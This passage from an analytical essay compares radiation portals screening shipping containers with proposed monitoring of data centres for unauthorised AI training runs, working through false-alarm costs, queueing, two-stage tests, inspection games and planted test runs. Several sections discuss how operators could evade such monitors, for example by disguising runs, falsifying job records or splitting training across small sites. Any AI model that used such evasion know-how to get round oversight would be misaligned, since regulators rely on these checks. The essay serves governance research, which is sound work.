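A portal observes a container for about 20 seconds, while a meter observes a 72-day run for about 300,000 times as long. In the port example, portals screen 20.8 million containers a year, for a total of about 13 years of observation time. The 1,000 meters collect 1,000 years of observation time over the same period.

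Ports could not do the same by scanning each container for longer. Scanning each of the 57,000 containers that arrive daily for a full day would take 57,000 detectors, and the DHS Office of Inspector General listed 444 at US seaports. Large data centres are few enough for each to have its own meter.

A port could add up evidence across containers by choosing a different item to screen, such as the shipper. The earlier one-second reading has a standard deviation of about 32 counts, so contamination that added 50 counts would be too small to notice in one container. Averaged over 100 containers from the same shipper, it would be about 16 standard deviations above the background. But slight natural radioactivity in ordinary goods would add up in the same way, so the port would also flag every regular importer of tiles.

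The same happens if officers scan one container of tiles again. The one-second reading is 16 standard deviations above the background, and a 20-second reading would be 71 above it. The longer scan makes officers more certain that the container is radioactive, which they already knew, but gives them no new information about the cause.

The tiles then leave the port, and the next load arrives in a different container. Hundreds of thousands of containers of naturally radioactive cargo reach US ports every year, and officers have to clear each one as a new item. Data centres stay in place, so if their workloads do not change, the regulator will flag the same 50 look-alike sites next year as it did this year.

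## What it costs to resolve an alarm

Clearing the 50 look-alike sites requires finding out what each one is computing, just as customs officers have to find out what is in a container that sets off a portal. Official reports give times and costs for the officers' work, but several of the equivalent steps for data centres have only been proposed.

### From a portal alarm to release

CBP requires officers to resolve every confirmed alarm by identifying what caused it and assessing the threat, according to DHS OIG's *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance* (2022). The driver hands over the cargo manifest, vehicle registration and driving licence, then drives slowly through a second portal. This second pass rules out random alarms. It can also help locate the source, as Geelhood and colleagues explain, because at a slow, steady speed a full load of tiles raises the count along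 the whole container, while a single object produces a peak. The truck then stops, and an officer scans it with a handheld isotope identifier.

GAO visited ten ports of entry for its 2006 report and timed some of these inspections. They averaged 20 minutes at one busy land crossing. At another site, a load of potassium hydroxide took about 35 minutes from alarm to departure, which officials called typical. If the identifier could not determine the isotope, officers consulted CBP's scientists, which usually added 20 to 30 minutes and sometimes an hour or more. CBP's Teleforensic Center gives officers this kind of advice, according to FreightWaves, a freight-industry news outlet.

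In one case the identifier reported uranium-235, a potential weapons material, in metal pails in a truck's cab. Officers isolated the pails and sent the readings to the scientists. They looked up past shipments involving the driver, importer and recipient, and contacted the recipient, who explained that the pails held traces of uranium hexafluoride for laboratory testing. The officers released the truck after X-raying the pails and checking the rules on warning placards. The identifier had correctly identified the uranium, so a better detector would not have cleared this alarm.

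Identifiers can also miss a threat. They work less well at a distance and through a container's metal wall, so GAO warned that officers who stayed outside might not find a smuggled source. At some ports, officers opened the doors and climbed in if the outside reading was inconclusive. In a laboratory test, the identifier model CBP used recognised barium-133 but missed the plutonium-239 that was with it.

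Officers can also look inside with X-rays or gamma rays. *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*, a study by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), reports that CBP does this for the roughly 5% of sea containers it considers high risk. Officers then open a container only if the image looks dangerous or does not match the manifest. CBO estimates the cost at $1.3 billion over ten years. If 12 million containers arrive by sea each year and 5% are imaged, that is about $200 per image.

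Unpacking is the slowest step. An imaging examination takes eight minutes and a manual one takes two hours, according to HigherGov's *CBP*, a copy of the agency's filing on its imaging programme. Most of the eight minutes is handling. FreightWaves' *New vehicle and container mobile scanner in Portland* describes a machine that scans a container in 15 seconds, but officers could examine only about 60 containers with it in an eight-hour shift. Newer machines let drivers stay in their cabs and can handle 50 trucks an hour instead of seven, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection*. GAO found that 52 of 153 planned large scanners were fully operational in February 2025.

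An ordinary nuisance alarm is fairly cheap to resolve, at about $43 of officers' time, based on the savings from CBP's revised portal settings. At that price, the 300,000 to 520,000 alarms a year before 2014 cost $13 million to $22 million a year. For comparison, CBP spent about $14 million a year maintaining its portals from 2018 to 2020, by DHS OIG's figures. An alarm that also required imaging and two hours of unpacking would cost about $600, not counting the cost of the delay to the cargo's owner.

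### How capacity sets the threshold

The expected-cost rule can justify inspecting every alarm even if almost all are false, but a port has limited officers and space. If it receives N containers a day and can inspect K of them, it cannot keep up with a false-alarm rate above K / N. One seaport GAO visited had nine terminals, each with about 8 to 12 alarms a day and usually one portal for secondary inspection. At 35 minutes each, twelve alarms take seven hours. If a more sensitive threshold doubled the alarms at such a terminal, inspections would take 14 hours a day unless officers could inspect several trucks at once.

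Geelhood and colleagues therefore start from how many alarms the port can handle. In the test described earlier, they used records of about 30,000 vehicles to find the alarm threshold that gave an acceptable false-alarm rate, and only then calculated the chance of detecting a threat. So two ports with identical portals may differ in how well they detect smuggled uranium because one receives more tiles or has fewer officers.

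Delays become serious well before a port reaches its limit. Suppose a team needs 20 minutes per truck on average, so it can clear three an hour. If alarms come at random and inspection times vary widely, the standard formula for a single queue is

average hours from alarm to release = 1 / (3 − alarms per hour)

With 1.5 alarms an hour, the average truck leaves after 40 minutes. With 2.4 it leaves after an hour and 40 minutes, and with 2.85 after six hours and 40 minutes. Raising the alarm rate by less than a fifth, from 2.4 to 2.85, quadruples the delay. At three or more alarms an hour, the queue keeps growing. Fewer alarms shorten the delay, and CBRNE Central reports that 70% of the sites with CBP's revised settings noticed safety improvements from less congestion and better traffic flow.

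Trains have the least room to wait for secondary inspection. At one seaport, a train held for inspection could block other trains and the entrance to a nearby military base, so the state port authority turned its rail portal off. CBP, which did not own the portal, told GAO that it would not impose a solution. At another port, CBP postponed installing portals because there was no space to park trains or uncouple a wagon that caused an alarm. Alarms disrupted road traffic less, and port operators told GAO that nuisance alarms had not greatly slowed trade.

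More thorough inspection of every container would run into the same limit. *Estimating the Operational Impact of Container Inspections at International Ports* simulated such a policy with detailed data from two large terminals. In the simulation, the procedure DHS then favoured for imaging and scanning US-bound containers abroad could handle only a small percentage of them.

Long runs of false alarms might also make officers careless. CBP's officers followed procedures in every inspection GAO observed, but they knew that auditors were watching. CBP officials considered nuisance alarms useful practice. The only lapse GAO saw was by a state port police officer, who did not collect a driver's papers after an alarm because the driver was familiar. One case is too few to estimate how often such lapses happen.

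### How a regulator could resolve an AI alarm

A regulator with a flagged data centre could take similar steps, starting with those that intrude least.

| Step | What it can establish | What it exposes | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the provider or customer | What they claim the work is | Little | Yes |
| Check a register | Whether anyone declared a run there | Size and dates of declared runs | Only in part |
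| Request logs | Chips, hours and level of activity | Scale and timing of projects | Providers have many of them, but rarely have to share them |
| Interview staff | Contradictions in the official account | Depends on the questions | Yes, if staff can speak freely |
| Visit the site | Number and type of chips | Layout and equipment | Yes, if the owner allows it |
| Re-run samples of declared work | Whether the work gives the recorded results | Model, code and data, unless well protected | Not between parties that distrust each other |

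A phone call costs almost nothing, but a developer with an undeclared run has a strong reason to lie. A refusal to answer may be more informative. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation if a party would not cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. However, an innocent company may also refuse an inspection that would expose valuable secrets, so a refusal is weaker evidence when the request is more intrusive.

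A register is useful only if the person handling the alarm can consult it. In 2006, CBP's officers had no access to the federal licence data for radioactive imports, so they relied on shipping papers, interviews and the driver's behaviour. CBP has since introduced automatic alerts for shipments whose licences need checking, but FreightWaves, citing GAO, reports that the alerts used only some of the relevant information. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the licence data is the notifications that developers send to the European Commission, which cover only models for the European market.

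A cloud provider could supply logs quickly, since it already keeps many of them. Copying them takes little effort, but a rival who saw them could learn how many chips a developer uses and perhaps when to expect its next model.

Scher and Thiergart believe that physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. The count gives the maximum computation the site could have done, but does not show what that computation was. If the owner also gave inspectors temporary access to the code, they could label the site's lawful jobs for the catalogue of harmless signals that Kimpson and colleagues suggest.

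Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the easiest methods to introduce, because they are fairly simple and have precedents. How well they work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Re-running work is the closest equivalent to opening a container. The data centre keeps a record of its jobs, and an inspector picks entries at random and repeats the computation to see whether the results match. A small sample can be enough. If 10% of the entries are false, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one false entry, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. If only 1% are false, the inspector needs to sample 299 for the same chance. The required sample size is the same for a record of a hundred thousand entries as for one of ten million.

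The computation itself could be cheap. Re-running 299 entries would cost about $5,000 if each covered an hour's work on a server with eight H100s, at $2 an hour per H100. The inspector would also need software that gives the same result every time, because small differences in how chips round numbers can change a model's output.

A dishonest company could still record real inference, exaggerate how long it took, and use the spare hours for training, and every entry would pass the test. Baker and colleagues would therefore also check that the declared work adds up to the site's total computation, which they would estimate with power meters or other sensors.

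The main difficulty is where to repeat the work. The inspector needs the developer's model, code and data, which the developer will not want on a computer the inspector controls. But the inspector cannot trust a result from a computer the developer controls. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one alternative, a tamper-resistant processor that monitors an existing chip, in less than two years. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress.

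A regulator also has to decide what to do while it investigates an alarm. A suspicious container stays in the port until officers release it, but a flagged data centre can keep computing. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks, so if inspectors took three weeks to arrive, the run would already be over. The regulator could order the site to stop, but then every false alarm would leave expensive hardware idle.

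### Are false alarms cheap if few companies can train frontier models?

Seferis and Fist expect unnecessary inspections to be a small burden because few companies can afford frontier training. This is a reason to expect few inspections, but each one could still be burdensome.

The rule may not keep the number of alarms very low, because it would flag nearly every customer who rents more than a few thousand advanced chips. The total cost depends on what the regulator does after an alarm. Asking 50 companies for their job records might take a few days of staff time at each. Stopping 20,000 H100s for a day costs $960,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so doing that at 50 innocent sites would cost $48 million. That is nearly half of the $104 million that 208,000 inspections cost in the port example.

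Most inspections would not need to stop the chips. Inspectors can read logs and count servers while a data centre is running, and could install meters during planned maintenance. Large training runs save their progress regularly, so a short interruption would lose little work. A regulator can therefore mostly avoid the cost of idle hardware, unless it needs to halt a suspected run.

Secrets are harder to protect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspection that re-runs work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a model worth $1 billion. The expected loss is $1 million per inspection, about as much as a day of idle chips, and nobody can undo a leak. Companies that can afford frontier training are likely to have unusually valuable secrets. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with anonymous identifiers in reports to the regulator. But there are so few customers of that size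 that a rival who saw the reports could probably guess who they were.

Inspections between states could have much more serious consequences. Baker and colleagues expect that governments may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. A government that wrongly concludes another is cheating may therefore resume its own training. The accused government may then restrict inspections, which would make the next alarm harder to resolve. Even a request to visit a data centre could look like an attempt at espionage. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that can also enforce a rule. For example, several parties could be required to approve any enforcement action.

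Seferis and Fist's claim is therefore reasonable when a domestic regulator asks for a provider's records, but much weaker when inspectors need a developer's model and data, or when a false alarm could damage a treaty. A regulator can limit these problems by using simple checks to decide which sites need an intrusive inspection, as ports do.

### Two tests in a row

Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 sites, one of which is carrying out an unauthorised run. The first test detects 95% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. The regulator then applies a second test to the flagged sites. This test detects 90% of the violators among them and, if its errors are independent of the first test's, wrongly flags 2% of the innocent sites among them. The last row of the table assumes instead that the second test wrongly flags half of these innocent sites.

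| Stage | Violators still flagged, on average | Innocent sites still flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After the first test | 0.95 | 50 | 2% |
| After the second test, independent errors | 0.86 | 1 | 46% |
| After the second test, shared errors | 0.86 | 25 | 3% |

If the tests' errors are independent, the second test has a likelihood ratio of 45 (90 to 2) and eliminates 49 of the 50 false alarms. If the errors are shared, the ratio falls to 1.8 (90 to 50), so failing the second test is only weak evidence of a violation. If the regulator stopped each remaining site for a day at $960,000, the innocent sites would lose about $24 million with shared errors, compared with about $1 million with independent errors. In both cases, adding the second test lowers the overall detection probability from 95% to 85.5%.

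A precision of 46% is too low for an accusation but high enough to justify a site visit, especially if only about two sites a year need one.

Both tests are likely to make the same errors if they measure similar things. A load of tiles sets off both portals, and a batch job could resemble training in both its power readings and its chip telemetry. A customer's contract or the provider's job records would have different weaknesses, such as missing entries and false statements.

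A less accurate second test may therefore be the better choice. Suppose a check of job records detected only 80% of violators and wrongly flagged 10% of innocent sites, but its errors were independent of the power meter's. It would leave five innocent sites flagged instead of 25, and precision would be 13% instead of 3%. However, the overall detection probability would be lower, at 76% instead of 85.5%.

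## Deterrence, evasion and violations that are never seen

Some would-be violators give up because they expect to be caught, and others move to a route that nobody screens, so the base rate depends partly on the screening itself. The examples so far do not include this effect, because they fix the number of violators in advance at one illicit container a year or one unauthorised run among 1,000 sites.

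Deterring smugglers can therefore make a screen look worse. In the earlier port example, one alarm in 23,000 was real if ten smugglers a year used containers. If fear of the portals persuaded nine of them to stop, precision would fall to one in 231,000 with the same equipment and settings.

### A simple inspection game

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. The following example uses invented numbers and covers a single data centre over one year. The operator decides whether to carry out an unauthorised run, and the regulator decides whether to monitor the site. An undetected run earns the operator G = $100 million and does H = $1 billion of harm to others. If the regulator detects the run, the regulator prevents the harm and the operator loses L = $300 million through fines and lost business. Monitoring costs C = $1 million, including the work of resolving false alarms,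 and detects a run with probability d = 80%.

The table shows the average result for each side in millions of dollars.

| | Operator carries out the run | Operator obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator monitors | regulator −201, operator −220 | regulator −1, operator 0 |
| Regulator does not monitor | regulator −1,000, operator +100 | regulator 0, operator 0 |

If the regulator always monitors, the operator obeys, and the regulator could then save $1 million by stopping. But if it stops, the operator gains by cheating. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing.

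Let x be the chance that the regulator monitors. The operator's average gain from a run is G − x × d × (G + L), which is zero when

x = G / (d × (G + L)) = 31%

Let y be the chance that the operator cheats. Monitoring prevents an average of y × d × H in harm, which equals its cost when

y = C / (d × H) = 1 in 800

This second result is the break-even point from the earlier rule for inspecting containers. In equilibrium, violations happen just often enough to make monitoring worth its cost. Because the fine doesn't appear in the formula, a larger fine would not reduce violations, though it would let the regulator monitor fewer sites. Reducing the cost of false alarms would reduce violations, because it would lower C. If false alarms account for half of the $1 million, eliminating them would halve the violation rate.

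The regulator does much better if it can publicly commit to a monitoring rate. If a law requires it to monitor a random 32% of sites every year, whether or not it expects to find violations, cheating is no longer worthwhile. Violations stop, and the regulator's average cost per site falls from $1.25 million in the mixed equilibrium to $0.32 million.

Deterrence then requires x × d, the overall chance that the regulator catches a violator, to exceed G / (G + L), here 25%. If the detection probability d is below 25%, even monitoring every site would not deter this operator. If a violator has nothing to lose from failure, L is zero and no imperfect screen would deter them. Some terrorist smugglers may be close to that, whereas a company has assets and staff that a government can reach.

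A developer may also be able to stay out of the system. In the model in *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a larger fine deters cheating but may discourage developers from taking part. Better detection deters cheating without that drawback, and reducing false sanctions both deters cheating and encourages participation. If the regulator in the example wrongly imposed the $300 million penalty on 10% of the honest sites it monitored, it would only have to monitor 34% of sites instead of 31% to deter cheating. But each honest operator would lose about $10 million a year on average, which is a strong reason not to join.

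### When the screen catches nobody

A regulator may catch no one because it deters every violation, because its detector is useless, or because the operators it watches never wanted to cheat. The expected number of catches is the number of items screened multiplied by the base rate and the detection probability, so a record of zero catches limits only the product of the base rate and the detection probability.

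Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 sites for ten years and finds no violations. It can be 95% confident that the violation rate multiplied by the detection probability is below about 3 in 10,000 per site per year. If the detection probability is 90%, the 1,000 sites together have at most about one violation every three years. If it is 1%, they could have 30 every year. A longer record with no detections would lower both limits, but the limit at 1% would still be 90 times the limit at 90%, so the regulator has to measure the detection probability some other way.

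### Cargo studies with an adaptive smuggler

Wein, Wilkins and colleagues (2006), in *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, modelled port security as a game in which the government first decides which containers to test, how and where, within a budget and a limit on congestion. The smuggler then chooses the option with the lowest chance of detection, so the government tries to make that lowest chance as high as possible. Three of the model's 11 layers of security come before the container reaches a port: certification of shippers, container seals, and software that looks for suspicious shipping documents. The foreign port and the US port then each have a neutron scan, a gamma-ray scan, imaging and a manual search.

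Under the policy at the time, only the containers that the software flagged, about 2–3%, went through any of these tests. Wein and colleagues estimated that this policy had around a 10% chance of detecting a smuggled weapon. They assumed a 5% chance that someone notices a broken seal and a 5% chance that the software flags the right container, which together give 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. They chose both values "somewhat arbitrarily" and tried to err on the generous side. The estimate therefore rests on their judgement about seals and paperwork, and it is out of date because CBP now scans nearly every container.

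In the model, raising detection to at least 90% means testing containers from trusted shippers too, and opening any whose contents are still unclear after imaging. This would cost roughly $2 billion a year at US ports or $11 billion at foreign ones. Radiation scanning accounts for only about 2–10% of the cost. Most of the money goes to imaging and manual searches, and the searches cost about 70% more than the imaging on average.

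The chance of detection needed to deter a smuggler is much less clear. Wein and colleagues treat 80% as probably sufficient in one calculation, but conclude that the level may be as low as 20–40%, so they recommend randomly inspecting that share of trusted containers. In the inspection game, a 20% chance of detection deters only smugglers who would lose at least four times as much from failure as they would gain from success, while an 80% chance deters those who would lose at least a quarter as much as they would gain. Nobody knows how a terrorist group would weigh the loss against the gain.

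*Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (2011) uses publicly available data in a similar game and finds that deterrence would probably require inspecting every container, unless the government could retaliate severely against the attacker. *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* extends the game to three stages and finds that a threat of retaliation announced beforehand may not be credible, in which case partial inspection may not deter as intended.

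### Are the portals worth their cost?

Merrick and McLay (2010), in *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, compared screening containers with radiation portals to not screening them at all. They assumed a 10% chance that someone would try to smuggle material for a dirty bomb in a container within ten years.

| Assumption | Base value | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of screening a container | $6 | $0–40 |
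| Cost of an inspection, including delay | $600 | $0–1,000 |
| Cost of an attack | $40 billion | $10–100 billion |
| Containers per threat | 2 billion | 200 million–20 billion |
| Detection probability | 80% | 60–100% |
| False-alarm rate per container | 2.5% | 1–10% |
| Chance that an inspection finds a threat | 90% | 10–100% |
| Chance of an attack if a threat gets through | 50% | 10–100% |

Without screening, attacks cost an average of $10 per container. An alarm raises the chance of a threat to about 1 in 62 million, which is too low to justify a $600 inspection, so the cheapest response is to release the container. Screening then adds $6 per container for the scan and leaves the $10 attack cost unchanged, for a total of $16. Portals are worthwhile only if removing them would increase smuggling attempts by at least 60%, and Merrick and McLay describe the purpose of screening at these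 base values as "purely deterrence". The required increase is 24% if an attack costs $100 billion and 240% if it costs $10 billion.

But if officers ignore every alarm, the portals deter only smugglers who don't know that. Inspecting after every alarm would add $15 per container and reduce the cost of attacks to $2.80, bringing the total to about $24. Screening would then be worthwhile only if removing the portals increased attempts to at least about 2.4 times their current number, instead of 1.6 times.

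False alarms cause most of that extra cost. If CBP's later 78% reduction in alarms applied here with no loss of detection, inspections would cost $3.30 per container and the total would be about $12. An increase in attempts of just over 20% would then justify the portals. The case for screening as a deterrent is therefore much stronger with the new settings than when Merrick and McLay wrote.

They concluded that detectors better able to ignore natural radioactivity would not change their recommendation, but this conclusion depends on a mistake in their decision tree. The tree gives a container the same chance of leading to an attack after a search finds nothing as before the search. A search that finds 90% of threats should cut that chance to about a tenth of its earlier value. Correcting this lowers the cost of inspecting after an alarm from $928 to about $638, which is still more than the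 $328 cost of releasing the container, so their main result still holds. However, they also tried a detector that alarms for only 1% of naturally radioactive loads instead of 80%. With the correction, using this detector and inspecting every alarm would cost about $9 per container, slightly less than the $10 cost of not screening, even if it deterred no one.

### Violators who go elsewhere

Merrick and McLay count every smuggler who stops using containers as a gain. They also expect smugglers to choose whichever route offers the best chance of success, so some would switch to another route. Suppose portals deter nine out of ten smugglers from using containers, and of those nine, six use another route and three give up. Attempts by container fall by 90%, but total attempts fall by only 30%.

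DHS has identified large gaps outside the official ports of entry, including the land border between crossings, private international flights and small boats. GAO reported that work to close these gaps had remained largely developmental since its 2009 review. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) still called for stronger measures against smuggling both within and outside legitimate trade. Wein and colleagues also wanted estimates of detection on routes their model did not cover. Without those estimates, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop in container smuggling is a reduction in smuggling overall.

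The number of potential violators can also change while the screening stays the same. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models what happens after a leading laboratory demonstrates a dangerous AI capability. Reproducing it becomes cheaper as chips and algorithms improve, so more actors have a reason to try. Export controls and cloud rules raise the cost for a limited time. Sytsma finds that governments can extend that time by investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. The costs of a monitor with many false alarms would grow quickly, because each additional site would bring its own look-alikes for inspectors to visit.

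### Testing the screen with planted violations

Because real smuggling is rare, officials measure detection by sending test sources through the system. In December 2005, two teams of undercover GAO investigators drove radioactive sources into the United States at the same time, one from Canada and one from Mexico. The portals at both crossings raised the alarm, and officers examined the vehicles with handheld detectors. The investigators then showed counterfeit shipping documents and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licences. The officers let both teams in without questioning the documents.

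The whole system therefore failed in both tests, even though the portals worked. GAO judged the material sufficient for two dirty bombs, though the NRC said its own threshold for concern was much higher. Two tests are too few to estimate the portals' detection rate. Portals that caught only 22% of such sources would still have a 5% chance of catching two in a row. But one failure is enough to show that a check is missing, and CBP agreed to work with the NRC on a way to verify licences.

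CBP also has its own covert testing team, which counts a test as a success only if officers detect the source and stop it. The team ran 144 tests at 86 locations between fiscal years 2006 and 2013, including 48 at seaports. GAO reviewed the tests in 2014 and reported that success rates differed between types of location, but the public version omits the rates.

Even the full results would not give a national detection rate, because the team did not choose test locations at random. It chose them based on their traffic, at managers' request or to follow up earlier tests. GAO calculated that 85 random tests a year among the 655 possible locations would give an estimate within ten percentage points. The team averaged 18 tests a year. Its budget for covert tests of every kind, including document fraud and smuggled farm products, was $1 million for five years.

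The tests were also easier than a real smuggling attempt might be. The team did not test the equipment beyond its technical specifications or try to exploit known weaknesses. Most tests used ordinary radioactive sources, and only one or two a year used a substitute that resembled weapons material. The results therefore mainly measure whether officers and equipment do what the procedures require, whereas an adaptive smuggler would look for cases the procedures do not cover.

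### Planted training runs

A regulator could test its monitoring of data centres in a similar way. Some owners would agree to carry out unannounced training runs at sites that had declared only inference. The owners would keep these runs lawful by entering them beforehand in a sealed part of the register, which the staff who handle alarms could not read. As in CBP's tests, a run would count as detected only if the staff investigated the alarm and reached the right conclusion.

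At $2 per chip-hour, a day of training on 1,000 H100s costs $48,000, so 85 such tests would cost about $4.1 million. They would cost much less if the owners used the time for training they needed anyway. Running the tests at many different sites would also show which harmless workloads cause alarms.

Planted runs could also help keep staff alert. In the earlier example with 50 look-alike sites, only about one flagged site in 52 had an undeclared run. With 50 planted runs a year, about half the alarms would come from training that was missing from the open register.

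However, a cooperative owner does not try to hide. Disguise greatly reduced detection in some of the experiments described earlier, so the regulator would also need a team that tries to defeat the monitor, and should report that team's results separately. IFP recommends shared hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre, which would give researchers a starting point.

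### Training outside monitored facilities

Runs spread over many small sites can escape a system that monitors only large facilities. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends countermeasures that do not depend on finding one large building: tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, examining companies' accounts, and setting thresholds for a cluster's memory and computing power. Seferis and Fist think it is probably feasible to detect a run that a developer has split up, but their method relies on records from cloud providers.

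Each countermeasure has its own false alarms. Suppose resales, breakdowns and clerical errors leave 2% of a country's two million advanced chips unaccounted for in its register. That is 40,000 chips, twice as many as in the 20,000-chip run used as an example throughout. A gap of 20,000 chips would stand out only if the register's error were well under 1%. Lower thresholds for clusters bring in more harmless sites. If they increased the number of monitored sites from 1,000 to 10,000 and 5% were still look-alikes, inspectors would have to clear 500 sites instead of 50.

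Whistleblower reports do not depend on a detection threshold. If 50 people know about an illegal run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 39%. An operator would presumably choose loyal staff, which would lower this chance. A treaty could also allow challenge inspections (short-notice visits to places that a country has not declared) so that inspectors could follow up a tip or a gap in the chip register.

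*The AI Regulator's Dilemma* cites the INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent for intrusive verification. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty and verified this through notifications, technical monitoring and on-site inspections. Inspectors could count chips much as they counted missiles. But a missile's presence was itself the violation, whereas a chip may have been used for lawful work or an illegal run.

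### One short passage or weeks of hiding

A smuggler has to get past the portal only once, in about 20 seconds, while a hidden trainer has to escape detection every day until the run ends. A portal with a 90% detection probability lets one smuggler in ten through. A monitor with only a 3% chance of detecting a run on any given day would miss about 11% of 72-day runs if the days were independent. They may not be, because a disguise that works on the first day may work on every other day. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, about one in eight of the best-disguised runs would probably have escaped the continuous test however long it lasted.

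The trainer also has to pay for the disguise throughout the run. If it slows the work by 30%, the 72-day run takes 103 days and, at $960,000 a day for 20,000 H100s, costs about $30 million more. The extra month also gives the monitor more time. If the daily chance of detection stayed at 3%, the chance of escaping detection would fall from 11% to 4%. The disguise would have to reduce the daily chance to about 2.1% just to make up for the delay it causes.

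Billing records, electricity data and former employees can expose an unauthorised training run months after it ends. By contrast, a container that passes the portal soon leaves the port, and officers cannot scan it again there. Late discovery of a training run might not prevent the harm, because the operator may already have copied the model, but the prospect of a penalty could still deter a company that expects to be in business the following year.
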